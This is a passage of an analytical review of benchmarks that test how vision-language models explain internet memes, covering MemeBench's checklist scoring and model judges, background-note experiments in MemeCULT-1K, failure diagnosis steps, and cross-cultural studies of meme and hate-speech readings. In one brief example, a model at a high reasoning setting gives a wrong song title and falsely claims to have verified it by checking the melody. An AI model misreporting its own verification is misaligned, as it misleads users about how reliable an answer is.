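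Checklist scoring replaces the rating with a list of yes-or-no requirements. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* used one to three requirements for each cartoon, such as mentioning that the shark sees the swimmer as groceries. A judge can usually decide whether an explanation meets a requirement more easily than whether it deserves a four. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which concerns long research reports, switching from three grades to two raised the agreement between model judges and people by about 20 points. Some of that gain comes from chance, since two judges are more likely to agree by luck when there are only two grades.

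### MemeBench's four layers

MemeBench (Wang et al., July 2026) applies checklist scoring to 1,253 memes from Bilibili, Reddit and Imgflip, of which 768 are Chinese and 485 are English. About half the memes concern anime, comics or games. Each meme has a human-written reference explanation, which Gemini 3.1 Pro helped turn into structured annotations. Automatic validation and a targeted review followed. The checklists average 12.2 items, divided into four layers.

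One of the memes shows a hamster pointing ahead and holding a badly drawn trident, with a Chinese caption that means "I am here to help you". The annotation divides the explanation as follows:

- Visual: the hamster, its gesture, the trident and the words of the caption.
- Identity: the Yellow Wind Sage, a character in the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*.
- Knowledge: the Sage is a rat-like demon who fights with a trident. He appears during a battle with a giant beetle to help the player, and shouts this line.
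- Reasoning: a cute, harmless animal is making a fearsome demon's grand entrance.

An answer passes a layer only if it satisfies every item in that layer, and it counts as a success only if it passes all four layers. For identity, an answer must give the exact name, so "a boy with glasses" fails if the checklist item is Conan Edogawa, the hero of a detective manga. A paraphrase is enough for knowledge and reasoning.

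This makes success a demanding standard. If a model had an independent 95% chance of satisfying each item, it would succeed on only about 53% of the memes. A 60% success score therefore doesn't mean that a model understands 60% of what is in a meme, or that it would give an ordinary user a poor explanation of the other 40% of memes.

The main results come from a closed-book test, in which the model gets only the meme and the question, with no search or added notes. The prompt lists what the answer should cover: a description of the picture, proper names, the background an outsider would need, and an explanation of the joke. Without these instructions, a model could fail just by being brief. But the scores therefore measure how well models do when they know roughly what the grader wants, and most people would give a chatbot less guidance.

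### Two model judges

Wang and colleagues used two model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, because marking 1,253 answers from each of 26 models by hand would have taken too long. Each judge receives the full annotation along with the answer, so it needs no prior knowledge of the meme. It marks each layer as passed or failed, and an answer succeeds only if both judges pass all four layers.

To check the judges, two people marked one answer for each of 150 memes, without knowing which model had written it or how the judges had marked it. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula as kappa = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>), where P<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which two markers agree and P<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. If half of the answers deserved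 a pass, P<sub>e</sub> would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.81 would mean agreement on about 90% of the answers.

When judging success, the two people agreed with each other at 0.84. Gemini agreed with the human marks at 0.78 and GPT-5.1 at 0.74. Requiring both models to pass an answer raised agreement with the human marks to 0.81. On the separate layers, the combined judges' agreement was highest for identity, at 0.88, presumably because an exact name leaves little to interpret, and lowest for the visual layer, at 0.76.

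Comparing 0.81 with 0.84 makes the judges look slightly better than they are. The 0.84 measures agreement between two people before they discussed their disagreements, whereas the judges were compared with the marks the two people settled on afterwards. Each person would normally agree more with those final marks than with the other person, because the final marks adopt that person's view on many disputed points. With only 150 answers, each kappa is also uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. One of the two people had written the original reference explanations, so the study is better evidence that the judges apply the references as intended than that strangers would mark the same way. Within those limits, the judges seem good enough to compare models that are several points apart.

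### Closed-book results

The table gives the results for ten of the 26 models, as percentages of all 1,253 memes. The last row gives the scores of the two people who explained 150 of the memes to check the references. They followed the same instructions as the models.

| Model | Success | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3 | 92.3 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 76.7 |
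| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7 | 86.0 | 68.7 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 72.5 | 58.7 | 55.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 28.4 | 65.1 | 47.2 | 42.8 | 47.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8 | 59.2 | 33.3 | 30.2 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct | 14.5 | 53.2 | 30.6 | 26.1 | 27.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 2.6 | 35.6 | 12.5 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
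| LLaVA-OV 8B RL | 0.4 | 18.8 | 9.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| People | 83.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 | 90.0 | 91.0 |

These scores are for models available in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better. The human score of 83.0% is a more realistic target than 100%, since informed readers also leave out things that the checklists require. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 22.7 points below the human score. Asking models to reason step by step before answering made little difference, and most models did worse on the Chinese memes than on the English ones.

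The success scores are much higher than the layer scores would suggest if the layers failed independently. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiplying the four gives

0.923 × 0.746 × 0.697 × 0.767 ≈ 0.37,

or about 37% success, compared with an actual 60.3%. Success can't be higher than the lowest layer score, which is 69.7%, so Gemini is much closer to that maximum than to the figure for independent failures. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol gives about 14%, compared with an actual 40.9%.

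Failures on different layers tend to occur on the same memes. When Gemini fails a meme, it fails 2.2 layers on average. It passes the visual layer but fails the other three on 12.1% of the memes. If the failures were unrelated, this would happen on fewer than 2%.

This is probably partly because some memes are more obscure than others. The layers also depend on one another. A model that doesn't recognise the Yellow Wind Sage is unlikely to mention his battle with the beetle or explain that the hamster is imitating him, so one gap in its knowledge makes it fail three layers. Four failed layers therefore shouldn't count as four separate weaknesses.

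Differences of a point or two between models mean little, because with 1,253 memes a score near 40% is uncertain by almost three points in either direction. Claude Opus 5 is 0.4 points ahead of Kimi K2.5, but Kimi would have been slightly ahead if either judge had marked alone. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the scores to require only three of the four layers, the overall ranking barely changed, although Kimi led Opus by 3.3 points.

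The choice of memes can matter more than the scoring rule. On memes about anime, comics and games, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 32.2% and Claude Opus 5 on 23.4%. On the rest, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on about 50% and Opus on about 53%, as calculated from the published scores. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above Opus in the table because half the memes are about anime, comics and games. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in every subject area, so its lead doesn't depend on this mix.

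### What a pass or a fail can mean

A checklist records what an answer mentions, which may leave out details the model recognized or background it could have supplied. Another of the memes, about having nothing to hold on to on a bus, shows the glowing feet of a ninja from the anime *Naruto*. The annotation lists three facts: ninjas make a supernatural energy called chakra by combining two other kinds, they can use it to stick their feet to surfaces, and it lets them walk on water or upside down. A reader needs only the second fact to get the joke. If the checklist requires all three, a model that explains the joke well can fail the knowledge layer.

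A pass can be equally misleading when the answer is written in the image. The Zhuge Liang meme has a Chinese caption that reads "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral", so a model that can read it could satisfy an item about his name without recognising his face. In an English meme about computer memory, the annotation lists "4 KB of RAM in 1969" and "8 GB of RAM Now" as entities to identify. Both are labels in the picture, so a model can copy them without any cultural knowledge.

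A list of required statements also doesn't necessarily penalise what a model adds to them. A model could satisfy every item and still invent a detail that isn't in the meme, which is one of the faults that Zhou and colleagues' raters looked for. Long answers probably have an advantage too, because they have more chances to mention each item. A tester could add items that an answer must not satisfy, such as "claims that the official is plotting against a rival".

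All this limits what the difference between the layers can show. All 26 models score higher on the visual layer than on the knowledge layer, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 22.6 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models lack the knowledge to interpret what they can describe. But the two checklists may not be equally hard. One missed item fails a layer, so the number of items affects the score. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each item right would pass a two-item layer 81% of the time and a four-item layer only 66% of the time, a 15-point gap that doesn't reflect any difference in ability.

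People were scored with the same kind of checklists, so their results offer a comparison. They scored only 7 points higher on the visual layer than on knowledge, and Gemini's gap was 15.6 points wider. This supports Wang and colleagues' interpretation, but the contrast is smaller when we compare failure rates. People failed the knowledge layer 3.3 times as often as the visual layer (10% against 3%), and Gemini 3.9 times as often (30.3% against 7.7%). By that measure, most of Gemini's gap could come from the knowledge checklists being harder and Gemini failing more often on both layers.

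Gemini failed the identity layer about four times as often as people did, compared with about three times for knowledge and 2.6 times for the visual and reasoning layers. These ratios are rough because people failed so rarely, and Gemini's scores come from the full set while the people's scores come from the 150 memes. Still, the ratios seem to strengthen the evidence from the 22.6-point gap that Gemini trails people in naming who or what a meme refers to.

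### Gemini as annotator, judge and winner

Gemini 3.1 Pro helped to write the annotations, is one of the two judges, and came first. This is a concern because model judges can favor their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied 12 model judges on yes-or-no requirements, including ones that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failed requirement when the answer was their own. On medical questions, where the requirements were more subjective, the bias shifted scores by up to ten points. A panel of five judges reduced the bias without eliminating it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another study of medical answers, withholding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect.

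Pombal and colleagues didn't test a Gemini model as a judge, so the size of any bias in MemeBench has to come from MemeBench itself. Wang and colleagues published the success scores that each judge would have given on its own:

| Model | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | GPT-5.1 alone | Both must pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.9 | 63.0 | 53.7 |
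| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.5 | 55.1 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.8 | 50.0 | 38.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.2 | 52.6 | 37.9 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first whether the judge is GPT-5.1 or Gemini itself, and the two judges' rankings of all 26 models are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. Gemini gives lower scores than GPT-5.1, including to its own answers, which it scored 9.9 points lower. That gap is about the same as for two models unrelated to either judge, Claude Opus 5 (9.2 points) and Kimi K2.5 (11.4). Each judge may slightly favour its own family, since the gap is only 5.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash but 12.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with GPT-5.1 as the only judge, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro would still lead GPT-5.6 Sol by 17.6 points.

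However, the second judge, GPT-5.1, offers limited protection because it is so lenient that it rejected few of the answers Gemini passed. Requiring both judges to agree lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by only 2.5 points from the score it had given itself. The final scores are therefore close to Gemini's own judgments, and they are trustworthy mainly because those judgments agree well with people's.

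None of this addresses Gemini's part in writing the annotations. If Gemini added facts that it tends to mention in its own answers, both judges would reward answers that mention them, so the judges' agreement would be no evidence against this bias. As a partial check, the two people who explained 150 memes without seeing the checklists passed them 83% of the time, so the items can't be very peculiar to Gemini. Gemini also failed about 40% of the checklists it had helped to write, presumably because it had a person's explanation when it annotated the memes but only the picture when it took the test. Gemini 3 Pro also came first on AVMeme Exam, where people wrote the questions and no model judge was needed.

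Gemini 3.1 Pro was probably the best of the 26 models at this task, though its lead may be overstated by a few points. Other researchers could test this directly by having people write new checklists for a sample of the memes, without help from any model, and scoring the same answers again. They wouldn't need to rerun the 26 models, because Wang and colleagues released the models' answers and the judges' marks.

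## Telling missing knowledge from other failures

A checklist shows what an answer leaves out, but not why. On about 16% of the MemeBench memes, Gemini 3.1 Pro explained the joke well enough to pass the reasoning layer but failed for some other reason. Wang and colleagues also published how often each combination of passes and failures occurred. By those figures, Gemini explained the joke acceptably in more than a third of the cases where it failed the knowledge layer.

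A tester can get closer to the cause of a wrong answer by supplying the missing background in a short note and asking about the meme again. If the model then answers correctly, it could presumably see the meme and work out the joke, and lacked only the facts.

### A thousand memes, with and without a note

Dipto and colleagues ran this experiment in MemeCULT-1K, published in September 2026. The set has 335 Bengali, 334 Hindi and 331 English memes from South Asia, with frequent references to cricket and cinema. Thirteen university students wrote the annotations, which give each meme three reference explanations in English and a background note of two or three sentences. Thirteen models then explained every meme in one sentence, once from the meme alone and once with the note as well.

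Gemini 2.5 Pro scored explanations from nine of the models on a scale of 1 to 5. Adding the note raised the average score from 2.57 to 3.43. Three human raters scored 100 memes per language and found a similar gain of about 0.8. All nine models improved in both Gemini's scores and the human ratings. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably need the notes less.

The biggest gains were on Bengali memes, among models that had done badly without help. GPT-5 Nano went from 1.98 to 3.64 and InternVL3.5-8B from 1.38 to 3.03, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 3.84 to 4.31. Gemini gained less partly because it started nearer the top of the five-point scale and had less room to improve.

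Dipto and colleagues also judged that 31% of the Bengali memes require prior cultural knowledge, compared with 41% of the English ones, and that fewer of the Bengali memes depend on recognising someone or something. If the notes helped only by supplying cultural knowledge, they should have helped more on English, but the nine models gained 1.14 on Bengali and 0.82 on English. This is probably because weaker models read Bengali poorly, and an English note tells them what the caption is about. A tester could check this by replacing the note with a plain translation of the caption.

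### Errors that survived the note

Two annotators sorted the faulty explanations from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 12B by main cause, and Dipto and colleagues report how often the note fixed each type. The Gemini counts below are calculated from their percentages and summed across the three languages. The last column gives Gemma's range across languages.

| Main cause | Gemini's errors | Repaired by the note | Share of Gemma's errors |
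| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong person, work, event or template | 92 | 25 | 7–12% |
| Gap in cultural knowledge | 53 | 13 | 34–63% |
| Misread language or wordplay | 43 | 9 | 9–21% |
| Incomplete account of the joke | 33 | 14 | 1–5% |
| Literal description only | 23 | 6 | 12–24% |
| Invented content | 19 | 5 | 4–5% |
| Contradicts or ignores the picture | 4 | 2 | 1–2% |
| All | 267 | 74 | |

Gemini mostly named the wrong thing, while Gemma more often lacked the cultural background altogether. But the note corrected only 28% of Gemini's errors and 16% to 22% of Gemma's, depending on the language. Gemma's average score still rose by 0.92, so many of its answers must have improved without becoming correct.

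The second row is the most puzzling, because supplying background notes fixed only 13 of the 53 errors that the annotators attributed to missing cultural knowledge. Either the notes often lacked the fact the model needed, or the annotators blamed missing knowledge for failures that had another cause. The second possibility is a risk whenever people diagnose a model by reading its wrong answers. Here, the annotators had to pick one cause even though several can produce the same bad explanation.

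Visual errors made up at most 2.2% of either model's errors in any language, and Dipto and colleagues take this as confirmation that perception isn't the main problem. But the figure is probably too low, because their prompt told models not to describe visual details, so a misreading of the picture would often not show in the answer. If a misreading led a model to name the wrong cricketer, the annotators would probably have classified the error as misidentification.

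### Notes that give away the joke

More seriously, some of the notes nearly explain the meme. In one example, the joke is that the cricketers Mushfiqur Rahim and Nurul Hasan Shohan both break the stumps before catching the ball. According to the note, the meme is about these two players making similar mistakes. Another note points out that children react differently when their mother comes home from the market than when their father does. A model could turn either note into a decent explanation without looking at the picture. A note limited to background would give the players' names and the rule about stumps, and leave the model to spot the shared mistake.

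The same 13 people wrote the notes and the reference explanations, so a model that paraphrases a note may also end up close to the reference. This especially distorts text-similarity scores. On the English memes, Gemini 2.5 Flash led InternVL3.5-2B by 55.8 to 49.4 without notes. With notes, the much smaller InternVL model rose to 66.1 and Gemini only to 58.2. Human raters still preferred Gemini's explanations, by 4.10 to 3.23. We would expect this pattern if InternVL was largely repeating the notes, but Dipto and colleagues didn't test for that.

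Human ratings correct the ranking, but they don't remove the copying problem. Raters have no reason to mark down a correct explanation for taking its idea from the note. InternVL's human rating also rose, from 2.11 to 3.23.

Dipto and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to give the model the note without the meme. If its explanation is just as good, the gain doesn't show that the model can interpret the meme once it has the facts. An even simpler check is to score the note as an answer. The rise from 2.57 to 3.43 is good evidence that the notes help, but without such controls it can't show how much of the original failure was due to missing knowledge.

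### Supplying only a name

Giving a model the meme's name reveals much less of the answer than giving it a note about the meme. In AVMeme Exam, adding the name raised open models' scores by about ten points, which suggests that they knew things about memes they had failed to identify.

Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, found a stronger version of this pattern on factual questions about pictures that aren't memes. They tested four models that reason before answering, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 12B, on 1,257 questions. A model judge read each wrong answer and its reasoning, and attributed 76.3% of the errors to misidentifying the subject of the picture. When the question gave the subject's name instead, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly. So in roughly 65% of all errors, the models had the fact but failed to identify the subject.

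*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. It tested four older open models on pictures of celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The models failed to recognise the subject in 9% to 23% of cases. In about 37%, they recognised it but answered wrongly even when the question named it.

The disagreement may come partly from differences in the models and questions, but the studies also define recognition differently. Vo and colleagues counted a subject as recognised if the model answered yes to the right name and no to three random names of the same type. "Is this Zhuge Liang?" is a much easier question than "Who is this?", especially when the alternatives are random. A model can pass this test without being able to produce the name, so a failure counted as missing knowledge here could count as failed recognition under a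 stricter test.

A name in the question can also help a model that has already recognised the subject. Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found that models were about half as good at recalling facts when they had to rely on a picture instead of a name. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) still found a gap when it tested only subjects that the model had first named correctly from the picture. When the question asked for someone's spouse or parent, a common mistake was to give the name of the person in the picture. The researchers hypothesise that the model identifies the person too late in its computation to look up anything else. If adding a name fixes an answer, the model may still have recognised the person, so a tester should check whether it could already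 name them.

### Whether longer reasoning can replace knowledge

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This may help a model recall a fact it learned, but it can't supply one it never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) makes this argument about text questions. Some reasoning helped most models in the study, but the gains shrank as the models reasoned for longer.

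Jiang and colleagues compared Gemini 3 Pro at low and high thinking levels on the main set of AVMeme Exam. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent, overall and on four of the seven question types.

| Question type | Sound only, low | Sound only, high | With video, low | With video, high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World knowledge | 68.8 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 83.1 |
| Contextual inference | 71.4 | 74.7 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
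| Humour and popularity | 71.8 | 70.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Usage and application | 66.0 | 70.2 | 72.2 | 71.0 |
| All questions | 71.2 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

World knowledge scores rose by 9.1 points with sound only and 5.8 with video. Thinking can raise these scores without adding facts, by helping a model recall what it has already learned. When asked about the death sound in *Grand Theft Auto*, Gemini at the low setting compared the sound to a slamming metal gate and chose "another world". At the high setting, it recognised the game, recalled where dead characters reappear, and answered correctly.

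Longer reasoning can also build on a mistake. At the low reasoning setting, Gemini mistook the kazoo interlude for "The Final Countdown". At the high setting, it answered "Shooting Stars", also incorrectly, and claimed to have confirmed this by checking the melody. Gemini 3 Flash, with minimal thinking, answered correctly.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that longer thinking helps little on questions about context and culture. That fits the results with video, where the drop on usage was only about two questions. It fits the sound-only results less well, since scores rose by 4.2 points on usage and 3.3 on context.

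Min and colleagues tested what kind of reasoning helps a model name a picture's subject. They chose questions that the model got right in one to seven of eight attempts, so it evidently had the knowledge. They then inserted a sentence into a failed attempt, just before the model's first wrong guess. Compared with inserting nothing, a distinctive clue, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting, raised accuracy by 13.3 points, while a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. The clues were strong hints, because another model had proposed them knowing the answer, and the researchers kept only those that let a model name the subject without the picture. Training two small models to look for such clues themselves improved recognition by only about two points.

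Wang and colleagues also tested models on MemeBench with a prompt that asked them to think aloud. This changed the success scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5 by 0.2 points or less, and lowered Qwen3-VL 235B Instruct's score from 14.5% to 11.4%. This is a weak test of reasoning, because the standard prompt already tells models to analyse the image step by step and lists the steps.

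The small average changes also mask many changes in individual answers. Gemini's score rose by only 0.1 points, but it got about 80 memes right that it had previously failed, and failed nearly as many that it had previously got right. Each model answered only once per prompt, so some of these changes would probably have happened if Wang and colleagues had run the same prompt twice. Without that comparison, a single corrected answer is poor evidence that the new prompt made the difference. The same caution applies to notes and names.

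### Assigning a failure to a step

Vo and colleagues combine several of these comparisons into a fixed series of checks. They discard any question that a model can answer when a blank white image replaces the picture. For the rest, they test whether the model recognises the subject and whether it answers the question. If it doesn't answer, they repeat the question with the subject's name included. They also create examples of visual failure by degrading clear images until recognition fails. Their questions have factual answers, so the series has no step for understanding a joke, but a tester could extend it to memes. For the picture of Zhuge Liang with an Oscar, the procedure might go as follows.

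1. Confirm the failure. Ask the same question about eight times. If some answers are right, the model has what it needs and uses it unreliably. If an answer explains the joke but omits a fact on the checklist, ask for that fact before concluding that the model doesn't know it.
2. Check perception. Ask the model to describe the picture and copy out any text. Correct its mistakes, without adding names that aren't in the image, and ask for the explanation again. A model that fails to name Zhuge Liang may simply have misread the caption, which includes his name. If the corrections are enough, the failure was one of perception.
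3. Check identification. Ask who the man is, without offering options. If the model doesn't know, supply only the name. If it can then explain the joke, the failure was one of identification. If it had already named him correctly but still does better with the name in the prompt, it has trouble getting from the picture to the facts.
4. Check knowledge. Without showing the meme, ask what Zhuge Liang did at Zhou Yu's funeral and what an Oscar rewards. If the model can't say, supply those facts, but not the connection between them. If it can then explain the meme, it lacked the knowledge.
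5. Check inference. If the model has the right description, names and facts in front of it and still misses the point, the failure is one of inference.

The tester should add each hint to the earlier ones, because a model may lack both the name and the story. At each step, the tester should ask several times and try the same hints without the meme. If the model can explain the joke from the hints alone, the hints give too much away and need rewriting. An unrelated note of similar length is another useful control, since any extra text may change an answer.

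Inference failures look rare in the MemeBench results. For the median model, only 2.2% of answers passed the identity and knowledge layers but failed on reasoning, while 13.0% passed identity but failed on knowledge. But a model that can supply all the names and facts unaided was probably trained on the meme or something like it. Inference may be harder when the material is unfamiliar and newly supplied in a note, which could be one reason the notes in MemeCULT-1K left so many errors uncorrected.

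## Testing across cultures and languages

To find out why a model's answer is wrong, a tester needs a right answer to compare it with. When readers come from several countries, the tester has to decide whose reading to treat as right.

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed people in five countries a meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German annotators judged it hate speech. On New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half for sexual offences, and a dispute over refugee policy followed. A reader who doesn't know about this might see only a joke about a trip.

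German readers can better identify what the caption refers to because they know the event. But knowing the event doesn't make them right about whether the meme is hateful, since someone else could learn about it and still disagree. Test designers can reasonably use the explanations of the community that uses a meme as the reference, as Wang and colleagues do in MemeBench, but when they ask for a judgement, they need to state whose judgement they are using.

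### How Chinese readers understood American memes

In *MemeBridge*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often Chinese readers agreed with American readings of memes, which they treated as correct. They asked 100 people in the United States to submit ten memes each, explain them, and describe how someone from another culture might misunderstand them. The instructions used the example "Netflix and chill", which a foreigner might take as a literal invitation to watch something. After a filter removed poor entries, GPT-4 standardised the wording and translated it into Chinese. Four other Americans rated each entry, and Zhu and colleagues dropped the memes that scored low on cultural significance, leaving 621.

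Sixty-three Chinese participants then answered questions about the memes, with two people per meme. They chose among three explanations: the American contributor's, the misunderstanding that the contributor had imagined, and another wrong one written by GPT-4. They chose the right explanation 58.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Their sentiment labels (positive, neutral or negative) matched the Americans' 45.0% of the time.

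Zhu and colleagues take these scores as evidence of a cultural gap, which very likely exists, but the scores don't measure it because no Americans took the same multiple-choice test. Some of the wrong answers may come from odd explanations or clumsy translation. GPT-4o sorted the memes into 529 that require knowledge of American culture and 92 that don't. If culture were the main obstacle, the Chinese participants should have done worse on the 529, but they did slightly better, at 59.7% against 54.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. The sentiment labels did show the expected pattern, with 43.5% on the cultural memes and 53.0% on the others.

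The sentiment labels have a different problem, because the Americans hardly agreed among themselves. On average, 66.2% of the four raters chose the most common label for a meme. Four people choosing at random among three labels would average 59.3%, since at least two of them must always agree. A score of 45.0% could therefore be due to the unreliable labels as much as to the readers.

The participants may also have been unusually familiar with American memes. Zhu and colleagues recruited them through university mailing lists and social media groups for Chinese international communities, so many of them probably live abroad. People living in China might find the memes harder.

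### Predicting a misunderstanding

In 17.1% of their answers (about 212), the Chinese participants chose the misunderstanding that an American had imagined, and in 24.0% (about 298) they chose the one that GPT-4 had written. The difference is too large to be chance. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Americans are often wrong about how Chinese readers will misread a meme, and suggest that language models could help them predict these misreadings.

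I̶t was not an even contest, though.

The contributors had to imagine "someone from another culture", while GPT-4 was prompted to play a native Chinese viewer. GPT-4 had also rewritten the Americans' suggestions to begin with "People might" or "Some viewers might". If those openings stayed in the questions, they would have shown which options were wrong. Choosing between two prewritten mistakes also doesn't show what a person would have thought unprompted. A better test would compare the predictions with the mistakes Chinese readers make when they explain each meme in their own words.

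Zhu and colleagues describe the gap as bidirectional, but they used only American memes and collected predictions only from Americans. It remains unknown how well Chinese readers would predict an American's reading.

### Models on the same questions

Zhu and colleagues gave the questions to four models, all now old. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the American reference.

| | Explanation | Sentiment | Emotion |
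| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 54.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 68.8 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 55.2 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| GLM-4V | 52.8 | 37.7 | 64.2 |
| Chinese participants | 58.8 | 45.0 | 48.9 |

The emotion scores are the least informative, because an answer counted as right if it included every label the Americans had chosen, even if it also included others. The Americans called 539 of the 621 memes humorous, so anyone who ticked "humorous" and "sarcastic" every time would have scored about 90%, more than GPT-4o.

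This also matters for the study's finding that models do better when told to answer as a native of the United States or China. Answering as an American made all four models worse at choosing the right explanation, by 0.9 to 7.4 points, but their combined scores still rose. For Qwen and Llama, this was mostly because they did better on the emotion labels, which count almost three times as much in the formula as choosing the right explanation. For GPT-4o and GLM-4V, the largest gain came from the explanations they wrote themselves, which became somewhat more similar to the contributors' own.

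Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, also had mixed results. Zhu and colleagues trained three of the models on 70% of the memes and tested them on 15%, or about 93 memes. Most scores rose, but GPT-4o's accuracy on emotions fell from 87.1% to 61.1%, which they attribute to overfitting, and Qwen became slightly worse at writing and choosing explanations. Qwen's large gains were in sentiment and emotion, where a model can improve just by learning which labels American raters tend to use. I would want to see Qwen get better at explaining memes from another source before concluding that the training taught it much about American culture.

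### Disagreement over hateful memes

Multi3Hate comes closer to isolating the effect of a reader's country, because people from all five countries judged the same memes. Bui and colleagues translated the captions of 300 English memes into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. At least five native speakers from each country (the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China) labelled each meme in their own language as hate speech or not, and the majority decided that country's label.

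On average, two countries disagreed on 26% of the memes. The United States and Germany disagreed least, on 22%, and the United States and India most, on 33%. All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes.

Much of this disagreement would have occurred without cultural differences. When Bui and colleagues grouped annotators from all five countries at random, two such groups still disagreed on about 21% of the memes. Nationality therefore seems to add about 5 percentage points of disagreement on average, and 12 between the United States and India. Seven bilingual people with ties to both countries attributed far more of the American–Indian disagreement to culture. About 85% of their explanations concerned matters such as social norms, history or sensitivity about minorities. But they knew that the two countries had disagreed, and people asked to explain such a difference will probably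 find a cultural reason.

Bui and colleagues then tested five large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, meme language and input format, the model's answers matched the American labels best. On the English memes, GPT-4o agreed with the American labels 75.8% of the time and with the Indian labels 63.1%. Writing the prompt in a country's main language did not significantly improve the match with that country's labels, and naming the country in the prompt tended to reduce it.

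These models may have absorbed American norms. However, a model that rarely labels anything hate speech would also look American, because the American annotators flagged the fewest memes, 51% compared with 63% for the Chinese annotators. Comparing each model's flagging rate with each country's would help to separate these explanations. Newer models may behave differently.

Translated memes can't include jokes that people in the other countries made for themselves. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore combined six existing datasets in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They found that translating a meme's caption before asking a model about it made detection worse. The words inside the picture stayed in the original language, however, which may have contributed to the errors. The researchers recommend prompting in the meme's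 own language, but this didn't help every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini did worse on average when it had no examples to follow.

Their six datasets also show why raw accuracy is a poor way to compare a model's performance across languages. The share of hateful memes ranges from 13% in the Arabic set to 58% in the German one. A program that labeled every meme harmless would be 87% accurate on the Arabic set and 42% accurate on the German set, without understanding either language.

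### Reading a difference between languages

In MemeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 76.7% of the English memes and 49.9% of the Chinese ones. The two sets differ in source and subject as well as language. The Chinese memes come from Bilibili and the English ones from Reddit and Imgflip. Anime, comics and games, which are harder for models, account for 59% of the Chinese memes and 36% of the English ones.

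Wang and colleagues also published the scores for anime, comics and games alone, which lets readers calculate the scores for everything else. Each cell below gives English first, then Chinese, in percent except in the last row.

| Model | All memes | Anime, comics and games | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7 / 49.9 | 64.9 / 47.1 | 83 / 54 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.4 / 33.1 | 36.8 / 30.4 | 63 / 37 |
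| Claude Opus 5 | 54.2 / 28.3 | 36.2 / 18.5 | 64 / 42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.6 / 32.4 | 32.2 / 26.4 | 55 / 41 |
| Number of memes | 485 / 768 | 174 / 454 | 311 / 314 |

Gemini scores 26.8 points lower on Chinese memes, and the mix of subjects explains only about 3 of those points. The gap is 17.8 points within anime, comics and games and about 29 points on everything else. If anime, comics and games made up half of the memes in each language, as they do in the whole benchmark, Gemini would still score about 24 points lower on Chinese.

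This still doesn't show that Gemini understands Chinese culture less well. The Bilibili memes may be more obscure than the Reddit and Imgflip ones, even when they cover the same subject. Wang and colleagues say that their results describe two samples of online culture, not the effect of a language. The most useful addition would be human scores for each language. If bilingual readers who know both cultures also did much worse on the Chinese memes, the memes themselves would be the likely reason.

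Gemini scored 20.2 points lower on identity and 22.2 points lower on knowledge for Chinese memes, but only 4.9 points lower on the visual layer, which includes copying out the text. Trouble reading Chinese text is therefore probably not the main cause of the gap. This may not hold for weaker models, as the Bengali results in MemeCULT-1K suggest.

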